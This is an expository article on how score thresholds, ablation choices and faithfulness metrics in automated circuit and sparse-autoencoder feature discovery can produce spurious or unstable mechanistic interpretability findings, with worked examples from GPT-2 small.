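# How Threshold Choices Create Spurious Structure in Automated Circuit and Feature Discovery

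## How discovery pipelines turn scores into findings

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. The first detailed studies of language models were slow because researchers picked one behaviour of one small model and disabled the model's parts in turn to see which ones mattered. Since about 2023, software has done much of this work by scoring every candidate part or connection and keeping those whose scores cross a set value, called the threshold. Researchers then describe what remains as the mechanism. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a different choice can give a different mechanism.

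### A transformer as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through layers containing two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks, process each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input.

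*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components pass information to one another. Each component adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, and later components take their input from that sum. A head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 11, because its output stays in the sum unless a component in between cancels it. If we draw the transformer as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another, almost every component has an edge to everything downstream.

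The number of edges grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is the field's standard test subject, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in one standard graph of the model. Of these, 28,512 run between heads, because there are 66 ways to pair an earlier layer with a later one, 144 pairs of heads for each, and three separate inputs to every head. Two of those inputs determine which positions the head draws on, and the third determines what it carries over. Another 3,744 edges run between heads and the MLP blocks or the model's input, 78 run among the MLP blocks and the input, and 157 lead to the output. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) still uses this graph.

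### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

In the indirect object task, a model completes prompts such as "After John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to", where the natural next word is "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made this task the field's standard example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

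Researchers use ablation to find what that answer depends on. They replace an activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input, and measure the logit difference. For the milk sentence, the other input might be the same sentence with the second "Mary" changed to "Sally". Neither John nor Mary then appears twice, so little in the sentence favours either name. If giving one edge its value from the "Sally" sentence makes the preference for John collapse, the answer depended on that edge. The results also depend on the replacement value. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an activation's usual level, and used averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

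A circuit is a subset of the model's edges that researchers propose as the mechanism for a particular behaviour, though some studies list components and leave the edges implicit. The circuit Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) puts it on a common scale as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on the normal prompts, and b′ is the full model's performance on the altered ones. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on the milk sentences and 0 on the "Sally" versions, and the circuit alone reaches 3.0, the circuit's faithfulness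 is 3.0/3.5, or about 0.86.

### Sparse autoencoders and latents

Heads and MLP blocks are large units, and each may do several jobs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks activations into smaller units. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few of them, b + Dz, where the columns of D are the directions, b is a constant offset and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), gives the usual training objective as a penalty for reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many directions. This objective does not measure whether the directions are meaningful, and people or other language models label them afterwards.

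Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. It has a direction and, on each token, an activation. A widely used public SAE for GPT-2 small represents the 768 numbers entering layer 8 using 24,576 latents. Latent 17,491 activates on text about encryption and has the automatic label "cryptographic keys". Its activation should stay near zero on the milk sentence, but it activates strongly if Mary hands over the keys instead.

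### Score, threshold, claim

Whatever the candidates are, the pipelines share three steps: scoring every candidate, keeping those past a threshold, and describing what remains as structure.

For edges, the score is usually the change in output when the edge is ablated, or an estimate of that change that takes less compute. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search and kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges for a task about comparing years. The threshold can also apply to the whole circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks edges by estimated effect, builds larger and larger circuits from the ranking, and stops at the smallest one whose faithfulness reaches 85%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored all 24,576 latents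 by how differently they activate when GPT-2 small fails the indirect object task and when it succeeds, then kept the 146 that passed a significance threshold.

The third step converts each edge's score into a true-or-false claim that the edge is in the circuit. With a threshold of 0.01, an edge that scores 0.0101 goes into the diagram and one that scores 0.0099 does not, although the difference is too small to justify treating them differently. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, distinguishes a soft circuit, which assigns each edge a real number, from a hard circuit, which assigns each edge 0 or 1.

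Sun also shows how much the method of converting scores into findings can affect the result. The study split two-number addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand and computed a soft circuit for each in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Two subtasks counted as sharing a circuit when the rank correlation between their edge scores reached a threshold α. At α = 0.4, all 64 belonged to one family. At 0.6 there were roughly five families, and as α approached 1 every subtask became its own family. About 80% of the families appeared between 0.58 and 0.79. The same scores can therefore support the claim that the model has one addition circuit, five or 64, depending on α. Sun checked the five-family reading with a map of the soft circuits that doesn't use α, and the same groups were well separated. This is decent evidence for the grouping, but weaker evidence that the number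 of families is five.

Thresholds are still necessary, because nobody can read 32,491 numbers as an explanation. The choice of threshold matters less when the scores fall into two clumps with a wide gap between them, since any threshold in the gap gives the same answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* reports that the choice hardly mattered for one of its search methods, which pushed all but a handful of edges to one extreme or the other. Another method left many edges between the extremes even after long training. Including some of these edges generally made no difference to performance, but it does change which edges appear in the circuit.

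### Four ways a finding can be spurious

A finding is spurious when the declared relation reflects noise, data statistics, architecture or analysis settings rather than the claimed mechanism. In a 2009 experiment, for example, a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that experiment, sorts interpretability's failures into four kinds. Three matter directly here: estimation error, several explanations that fit equally well, and measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about. The fourth, an explanation that fits badly even at its best, is easier to notice. Structure already present in the data or architecture needs its own check because it can produce large, repeatable scores.

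**Sampling noise.** Scores come from a limited set of prompts, so an edge with no real effect will sometimes score well by luck. How often depends on how many edges there are to be lucky. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, works a small case: 20 tests at the 5% level, with nothing to find, produce one false positive on average, and if the tests are independent there is a 64% chance of at least one. The same sum for GPT-2 small's edges is

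32,491 × 0.05 ≈ 1,625.

If none of the model's 32,491 edges mattered, testing each at the 5% level would still yield about 1,625 significant edges. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges, or 325 to 650, so chance alone would produce at least twice as many edges as such a circuit contains. Even if 300 edges mattered and the test detected all of them, the other 32,191 would yield about 1,610 false positives, and 84% of the significant edges would be spurious.

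The average of 1,625 does not depend on whether the tests are independent, but the spread around it does. If the tests were independent, the count would fall within about 80 of the average in 95% of runs. Because edges that share a component have related scores, the count in a single run could be much further from the average.

This figure does not estimate the errors in any published circuit. Many circuit searches use no significance test. They set a threshold on effect size or keep a fixed number of top-scoring edges, in which case they return that number even when no edge matters. Such a threshold has some false-positive rate, but readers can't determine it from the threshold alone. A significance test would also pass a great many trivial edges given enough prompts, because few edges in a trained network are likely to have an effect of exactly zero. The number of candidate latents is similar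 to the number of candidate edges, but there are far more pairs of latents. A dictionary of 24,576 latents contains about 302 million pairs, and 5% of those is 15 million. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes multiple comparisons as a problem that has "plagued interpretability research". Statistical corrections exist, but they address only this source of error.

**Structure already in the data or the architecture.** Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported 146 latents that survived a strict correction. The strongest, number 17,491, was the "cryptographic keys" latent, which was on average 56 times more active on failed prompts than on successful ones. The latent was tracking the word "keys", so its activity is not evidence that the idea of encryption interferes with the model's handling of names. The prompts used eight objects for one person to hand to another, including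 "the keys". GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 prompts with keys in them and only 19 of the other 255. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution, the number of correct answers on the 45 keys prompts fell from three to two.

More prompts of the same kind would have made the correlation look even stronger. Failures with the word "keys" appeared in all five randomly generated prompt sets, including the original, at rates between 75.0% and 93.3%, but latent 17,491 ranked first in only one. The evidence therefore supports an effect of the word but not the mechanism inferred from the latent.

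A network's architecture can also produce spurious findings. The residual stream carries each token's initial vector forward even in an untrained network, so a tool that looks for word-related structure may find it in a network with random weights. To check for this, researchers can run the same pipeline where the claimed mechanism is known to be absent. The result is called a null baseline.

Even with perfect data and no noise, several circuits may meet the criteria equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had 535.8 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that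 were consistent with the activations. In repeated experiments with other logic gates and network sizes, no network had exactly one such interpretation.

A pipeline that returns one of the 85 circuits makes no error about that circuit, but calling it "the XOR circuit" wrongly implies that it is the only one. Méloux and colleagues concede that toy networks may differ from large language models, and that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which of the answers they have. Language models do show at least one ingredient of the problem. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying names only when the usual heads are ablated. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models and found that circuits with different edges did the same computation.

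A circuit's faithfulness score may not measure what is claimed. Ablating everything outside the circuit also changes the inputs to everything inside it, so a circuit can score well because it works well on those altered inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the full model's answers on new prompts.

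Some of that disagreement is expected, because their faithfulness score compares whole probability distributions and their behavioural test compares only final answers, so a small shift in probability can flip an answer. The behavioural test is also an imperfect check because it runs the circuit with its surroundings ablated. Still, when Geng and colleagues restored selected activations from the intact model in 100 of the persistent reversals, 96 were corrected. These were chosen cases, so 96% is not a general rate, but the result suggests that the altered inputs were a cause. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because it would have applied the same score more strictly.

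## How a threshold on edges produces a circuit

Conmy and colleagues introduced Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) to automate what researchers had been doing by hand. It starts from the model's whole graph, tries removing each edge, and makes the removal permanent if the output changes by less than a threshold, τ (tau).

### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC needs a set of prompts that show the behaviour, a matching set of altered prompts that don't, and a value for τ. It measures change in the output with KL divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A run goes like this:

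1. Run the model on the altered prompts and store every activation.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input, so that each node comes up only after everything downstream of it.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Give the edge its value from the altered prompt, along with all the edges already deleted, and compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the predictions of what is left.
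4. If the divergence rose by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

With G for the full model, H for the current graph and H_new for the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

KL(G‖H_new) − KL(G‖H) < τ.

The remaining edges form the circuit. τ limits the damage from each deletion, not the total damage. A thousand deletions that each do just under 0.005 of damage could add up to nearly 5.

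In practice, most deletions increase the divergence by far less than τ. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that fills in variable names in Python documentation, known as the Docstring task. At τ = 0.005, it deleted 1,119 of the model's 1,377 edges, leaving 258, and the total divergence was only 0.33. At τ = 0.095, it left 34 edges, with a divergence of 1.2. The 258-edge circuit includes an attention head that an earlier manual study had described as helpful but non-essential, but the 34-edge circuit doesn't, so whether that head counts as part of "the Docstring circuit" depends on τ.

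The indirect object task in GPT-2 small gave a similar result. At τ = 0.0575, on a simplified version of the graph, ACDC found nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. It missed the "negative" heads, which push the model away from the right name. On the full graph at τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 edges and did find negative heads, but it also kept several heads that are not in the hand-made circuit. Those heads could be spurious, or the hand analysis could have overlooked them.

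Across the paper's experiments, τ ranges from 0.00398 to 0.5623, a factor of about 140. The models and tasks differed, and some runs replaced KL divergence with a task-specific measure, so a single value is unlikely to suit them all. Still, a researcher starting on a new task has little guidance for choosing τ.

### A circuit that no threshold returns

Suppose a model's output is A OR B, where A and B are components that each copy the same input. On the normal prompt the input is 1, so A, B and the output are all 1. On the altered prompt everything is 0.

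ACDC tests A's edge first. With A set to 0 and B still at 1, the output stays at 1 and the divergence doesn't rise, so ACDC removes A's edge at any positive τ. It then tests B's edge. With both inputs now at 0, the output flips to 0 and the divergence rises by some amount D. ACDC keeps B's edge if τ is at most D and removes it otherwise, so the resulting circuit contains either B's edge alone or neither edge. Testing B first would leave either A's edge alone or neither edge. The correct circuit contains both edges, and no positive τ returns it. Setting τ to zero would keep both, but it would also keep every edge whose removal changes nothing.

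Conmy and colleagues built this case as a tiny transformer with two heads, whose outputs x and y feed into 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. ACDC recovered only one of the two heads, as expected from the argument.

The order of testing is therefore also a setting. By default, ACDC tests edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads first. For the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the researchers switched to ascending head numbers because it gave better results. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so part of the resulting circuit depends on an arbitrary numbering. Real models are rarely as simple as an OR gate, but GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the usual heads are ablated, which creates the same kind of redundancy.

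### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC is slow because every test needs a new run of the model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC took 18,783 seconds, more than five hours, for 200 indirect-object prompts on a current data-centre GPU, while edge attribution patching (EAP) took 21 seconds.

EAP estimates all the effects together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned an existing gradient approximation into a circuit-finding method. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

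(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L(s),

where z_u is u's output on the normal prompt s, z′_u is its output on the altered prompt, and ∇_v L(s) is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the model's normal operating point. Multiplying it by the size of the change predicts how much the loss would move if the slope stayed constant. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply everything needed for every edge.

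The slope usually doesn't stay constant. On the Docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the true effects of ablating each edge and found an R² of only 0.27. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, so EAP overstated effects roughly twofold. EAP still matched hand-made circuits well, which Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute to the ranking of edges mattering more than the accuracy of their sizes. A threshold of 0.05 on an EAP score is therefore not equivalent to a threshold of 0.05 in ACDC. Most users avoid the problem by keeping the n highest-scoring edges, which implicitly sets the threshold at the score of the nth edge.

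EAP does worse when the gradient is zero. In the OR network, lowering A slightly from 1 has no effect while B is 1, and vice versa, so EAP gives both edges a score of zero. Every edge in any model also scores zero if the loss is KL divergence from the model's own normal output, because that divergence is at its minimum when nothing is ablated, so its gradient there is zero.

Hanna and colleagues designed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to get around this. It averages the slope over several inputs blended between the altered prompt and the normal one:

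(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1 to m,

where x and x′ are the numerical representations of the two prompts and m is the number of steps, usually 5. The OR network shows what the averaging buys. When the shared input is below one half, raising A raises the output one for one. Above one half, it does nothing. Averaged over the whole path, each edge scores 0.5. With five steps, two of the five blends fall on the sloping part, and each edge scores 0.4. Any threshold below 0.4 now keeps both.

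EAP-IG scores each edge as if the rest of the network were intact, and Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built from exact ablation effects were sometimes more faithful. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) shows that independent scores can miss heads that work in combination. In the indirect object task, one group of heads stops later heads from copying the repeated name. These heads score low individually, so plain EAP lost some of them when it kept few edges. Gu, Nair and colleagues set a very low EAP threshold to keep these heads, then ran a slower method on the remaining edges. They had not optimised the EAP threshold, and the slower method could not recover anything that threshold excluded.

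### Signed or absolute scores

An edge can matter by helping the right answer or by hurting it. Suppose n is 2 and three edges have scores of +0.9, +0.3 and −0.5, where a positive score means ablating the edge makes performance worse. Selecting by signed score keeps +0.9 and +0.3, while selecting by absolute score keeps +0.9 and −0.5. The signed circuit performs the task better, perhaps better than the full model, but the absolute one more closely describes what the model does. Hanna and colleagues used absolute scores for this reason. They also found that a greedy search through the graph gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges, and they then removed edges that led nowhere, so the final circuit could have fewer than n edges.

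Using KL divergence as the loss discards the direction of an effect. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that KL penalizes every shift in probability equally, and that EAP-IG with this loss can omit components with important negative contributions. A diagram may therefore lack negative edges because of the loss and the selection rule, rather than because the model has none.

These methods remain the standard tools. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the usual workflow as scoring edges with EAP or EAP-IG, ranking them by absolute score, applying a threshold and, optionally, testing the surviving edges directly. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to locate the part of a language model to change when editing its knowledge, and *MINAR* (2026) adapts EAP and EAP-IG to networks that process graphs. Two papers from November 2026 also cover ACDC. *Understanding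 AI from the Inside*, a review, presents it with its threshold τ, and *The Tangled Web They Weave* uses ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG as comparison methods, with every method keeping the same number of connections.

### Sweeping the threshold against a known circuit

If the correct circuit is already known, researchers can compare a method's output with it at every threshold τ. The true-positive rate is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method found, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it included. Plotting the first rate against the second as τ changes gives an ROC curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that perfectly separates the circuit's edges from the rest and about 0.5 for one that guesses.

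Conmy and colleagues did this for three language-model tasks and two networks compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into a transformer, so that the true circuit is known by construction. One compiled program reverses a list and the other tracks what proportion of the items so far are the letter x. The areas for ACDC were:

| Task | KL, altered prompts | Task measure, altered prompts | KL, zeros | Task measure, zeros |
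|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Comparing years | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Tracr, proportion | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reverse | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

The column headings give the measure of change and the values that replaced each deleted edge. (The compiled networks don't output probabilities, so KL doesn't apply to them.)

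An area of 0.200 is very poor. An ROC curve never falls as it moves right, so ACDC found at most 22% of the true edges, or three of the 15 in the list-reversing circuit, at any threshold in the sweep that wrongly included fewer than 10% of the other edges. When the researchers replaced deleted edges with zeros instead, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly, and they report that any positive τ would work. They presumably mean any τ in the range they tried, since a large enough value deletes every edge.

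In the compiled networks, the result depends heavily on the replacement value. Components that encode only a token's position have the same value on the normal and altered inputs, so swapping the values changes nothing and ACDC deletes the components at any τ. Conmy and colleagues could recover them only by scrambling the position information in the altered inputs. With zeros as the replacement, the compiled networks have the wide gap between used and unused edges that makes a threshold harmless. In trained language models, however, switching from altered prompts to zeros lowered the area on all three language tasks when KL was the measure, and on the indirect object task the area fell almost to the level of guessing.

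A circuit can also contain many wrong edges despite a high area under the curve, because almost all edges lie outside the reference circuit. The indirect-object reference contains 1,041 of the 32,923 edges. If a threshold kept half of those 1,041 edges with a false-positive rate of 1%, the resulting circuit would have about 520 correct edges and 319 wrong ones, so 38% of it would be spurious by the reference's standard.

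Conmy and colleagues warn that the published circuits used as that standard probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. The original studies mostly named groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to translate these into edges. For the indirect object task, they connected every member of a group to every member of the groups it feeds. For the year-comparison task, the connections that the original study described into one set of heads would have made up more than half the circuit, so they compromised on a smaller set. Geng and colleagues later represented the same three published circuits with 963, 235 and 24 edges, compared with 1,041, 262 and 37 in Conmy and colleagues' versions.

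The Docstring reference circuit does its task poorly. Run by itself, it scores the wrong variable name above the right one on average, with a logit difference of −1.6, compared with +0.48 for the full model. In Geng and colleagues' tests it reproduced only 34% of the full model's answers, and circuits of the same size from two automated methods averaged 36% and 37%. ACDC's near-perfect area on this task shows that it agrees with the hand-made circuit, but this is weaker evidence that either one is right. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on networks with scrambled weights, a null baseline that needs no reference circuit.

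### Averaging over circuit sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tried to keep the threshold out of comparisons altogether. They build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, measure the faithfulness f of each, and summarise the curve with two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where C_k is the circuit containing a share k of the edges and k runs from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the full model, including doing the task too well, and 0 is best. The pair corresponds roughly to signed and absolute selection.

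EAP-IG did best on average on both. Researchers now commonly use the benchmark to compare methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) ranked competing methods by it, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used CMD to test a replacement for integrated gradients.

Averaging removes the choice of one threshold but requires a choice of weights. These integrals weight every percentage point of circuit size equally, so circuits with at most 2% of the edges, the size Hanna and colleagues aimed for, make up only 2% of the score. A method whose circuits fail completely up to 2% of the edges and are perfect from 5% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.03. EAP and EAP-IG both scored 0.03 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, so the score alone can't rule out that their small circuits were bad. Randomly chosen circuits scored 0.75 on that task, which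 is the value the formula gives if a circuit with half the edges still recovers nothing.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known indirect-object circuit and used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each method identified the circuit's edges. The version of EAP-IG that did best on faithfulness scored 0.71, while ordinary EAP with average values as replacements scored 0.78. Exact ablation of each edge scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores, perhaps partly because it takes so much computation that the researchers used fewer prompts. The method with the best average faithfulness is evidently not always the best at finding the right edges. Average faithfulness also wasn't meant to produce a single circuit, so someone who wants one diagram to study still has to pick a size.

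### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, treats the choice of edges as something to train. Each edge gets a mask between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its normal value, at 0 its value from the altered prompt, and in between a blend. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's. A second term in the loss pushes the share of removed edges, s, towards a target t:

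λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where the λs are weights that training also adjusts.

Because the masks train jointly, the method can account for edges that matter in combination. With 200 indirect-object prompts and about 3.4% of the edges kept, its circuits had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. It also recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, again with zeros as replacements. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges that answered 79.25% of true-or-false logic questions correctly, compared with 82% for the whole model.

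The target t serves the same purpose here as τ, which this method doesn't use. Bhaskar and colleagues varied t up to 1.1, even though removing 110% of edges is impossible, because training tends to settle slightly below the target. After training, each mask must still be rounded to 0 or 1. They take the average mask value as the share of edges to keep and search for the rounding threshold that keeps that share. This threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. They note that a user can choose a different one to get exactly the sparsity they want.

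The OR problem also remains. Keeping only A's edge reproduces the output perfectly and incurs a lower sparsity penalty than keeping both, so the training objective favors dropping one of them. Conmy and colleagues tried an older mask-learning method on their OR network, and it found only one of the two heads.

The random starting point also affects which edges survive. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the training with 12 seeds on each of three tasks. Sparsity and faithfulness barely changed, but the Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits was usually between 0.5 and 0.7. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.6 means that each shares three quarters of its edges with the other.

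### Choosing the threshold by faithfulness

Many researchers choose the smallest circuit that reaches a minimum faithfulness score, such as 85%. This works only if a higher score reliably indicates a better circuit.

A more faithful circuit doesn't always give better answers than a less faithful one of the same size, as the misranked pairs in an October 2026 study by Geng and colleagues show. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method called Edge-SP on 14 tasks, four using language models with published circuits and ten using small networks with known mechanisms. They ran each method 30 times per task, with a different random seed and 100 discovery prompts each time, producing 1,680 circuits. They cut each circuit to the size of the task's reference circuit so that none could score better just by being larger. For ACDC, they replayed its deletions and stopped when the circuit reached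 that size. They scored faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 new prompts and used another 100 to measure how often each circuit gave the right kind of answer. For most tasks this was the full model's own answer, and for comparing years it was any year later than the starting one.

The table gives the share of misranked pairs for the four language-model tasks, with the average loss in percentage points of correct answers in brackets:

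| Method | Values from other prompts | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The columns differ only in what replaced the edges outside the circuit when the researchers computed faithfulness. The circuits and the test of their answers stayed the same.

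The losses in the first column are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so chance probably accounts for some of these reversals. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the last column, where choosing by faithfulness gave the worse circuit in around two out of five pairs, and the average loss in those cases was nearly 12 points for Edge-SP. Changing the score helped little. With values from other prompts and all four methods pooled, logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and probability difference 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL.

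The study compared circuits of equal size, whereas someone choosing a threshold compares circuits of different sizes. Adding edges usually improves both a circuit's faithfulness and its answers, so faithfulness scores can still be used to distinguish a very poor 30-edge circuit from a good 1,000-edge one. They are much less useful for choosing between neighbouring thresholds, where the circuits perform almost equally well. The 85% rule depends on that kind of choice because it stops at the first circuit to pass 85%, and a small change in the score can change which circuit that is.

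A minimum of 85% also sets no upper limit, so a circuit can pass by doing the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. The 258-edge Docstring circuit would pass this way, with a logit difference of 0.58 compared with the full model's 0.48.

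## How far circuits change across defensible settings

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation as well as the circuit, so the same circuit can pass an 85% minimum under one ablation and fail it under another. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured this effect by rescoring published circuits with small changes to the method.

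### One circuit, many scores

In every ablation experiment, researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what replacement value to use, and which token positions to ablate. They also decide whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

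Miller and colleagues' main test case was the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, which left in place every connection among the circuit's heads, including ones that weren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues kept only the circuit's edges, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions the circuit specifies, lowered the score, and using activations from individual prompts instead of averages also tended to lower it.

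Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. It also gives some single prompts scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model barely prefers either name on those prompts, so the calculation divides by a number near zero. The scores vary widely even without these outliers, with the middle half of the prompts covering a range of up to 50 percentage points.

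Some of these differences are legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Replacing activations with zeros removes everything a component carries, so the circuit has to include the components that lead the model to predict a name. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right one. ACDC did poorly on the compiled list-reversing network because it searched with altered prompts, while the reference circuit contained the edges needed when activations are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues redefined the reference as the edges needed with altered prompts, ACDC and two other methods recovered both compiled circuits perfectly.

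A researcher with a clear question can sometimes use it to rule out an ablation. It is harder to choose the number of prompts to average over in this way, yet the indirect object circuit's score rose steadily with that number.

Later work hasn't settled on one ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses averages because swapping activations between paired prompts gave good scores too easily and produced unsatisfying circuits. Swapping also misses any crucial activation that is the same on both prompts. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues randomly edited published circuits without changing their size, then checked how often the version with worse answers scored higher on faithfulness. For pairs of edited year-comparison circuits, this happened 4.4% of the time with values from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros. When they compared the published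 indirect object circuit with its edited versions, the rate was 3.9% with zeros but 33.9% with averages.

Testing edges instead of components also has inconsistent effects. It raised the indirect object circuit's score, but in the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues it cut accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping all the outgoing edges of every component that has at least one in the circuit.

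Some results are stable across settings. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads to find GPT-2 small's backup heads. Its ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across four replacement values, while a ranking based on ablating one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753.

### One task, 15,840 specifications

Most of these tests changed one or two settings at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) varied seven kinds of choice in combination, including the ablation, evaluation metric, threshold rule and random seed, again for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Every option came from a published implementation. The grid contained 15,840 complete sets of choices, called specifications. Mahale pre-registered the study with a timestamped plan before the main run, so the grid could not be adjusted afterwards to exaggerate the disagreement.

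The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and circuits are an obvious candidate for evidence. Mahale therefore asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool, but different reasonable settings, would file the same description. A fixed program, not a language model, turned each circuit into a short structured claim that included its layers and size, so differences in wording can't account for the disagreement.

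The main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1),

where N is the number of specifications that produced a claim, n_c is the number that produced claim c, and the sum runs over all the different claims. If six of ten analysts say "early layers" and four say "late layers", 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, and the flip rate is 53%.

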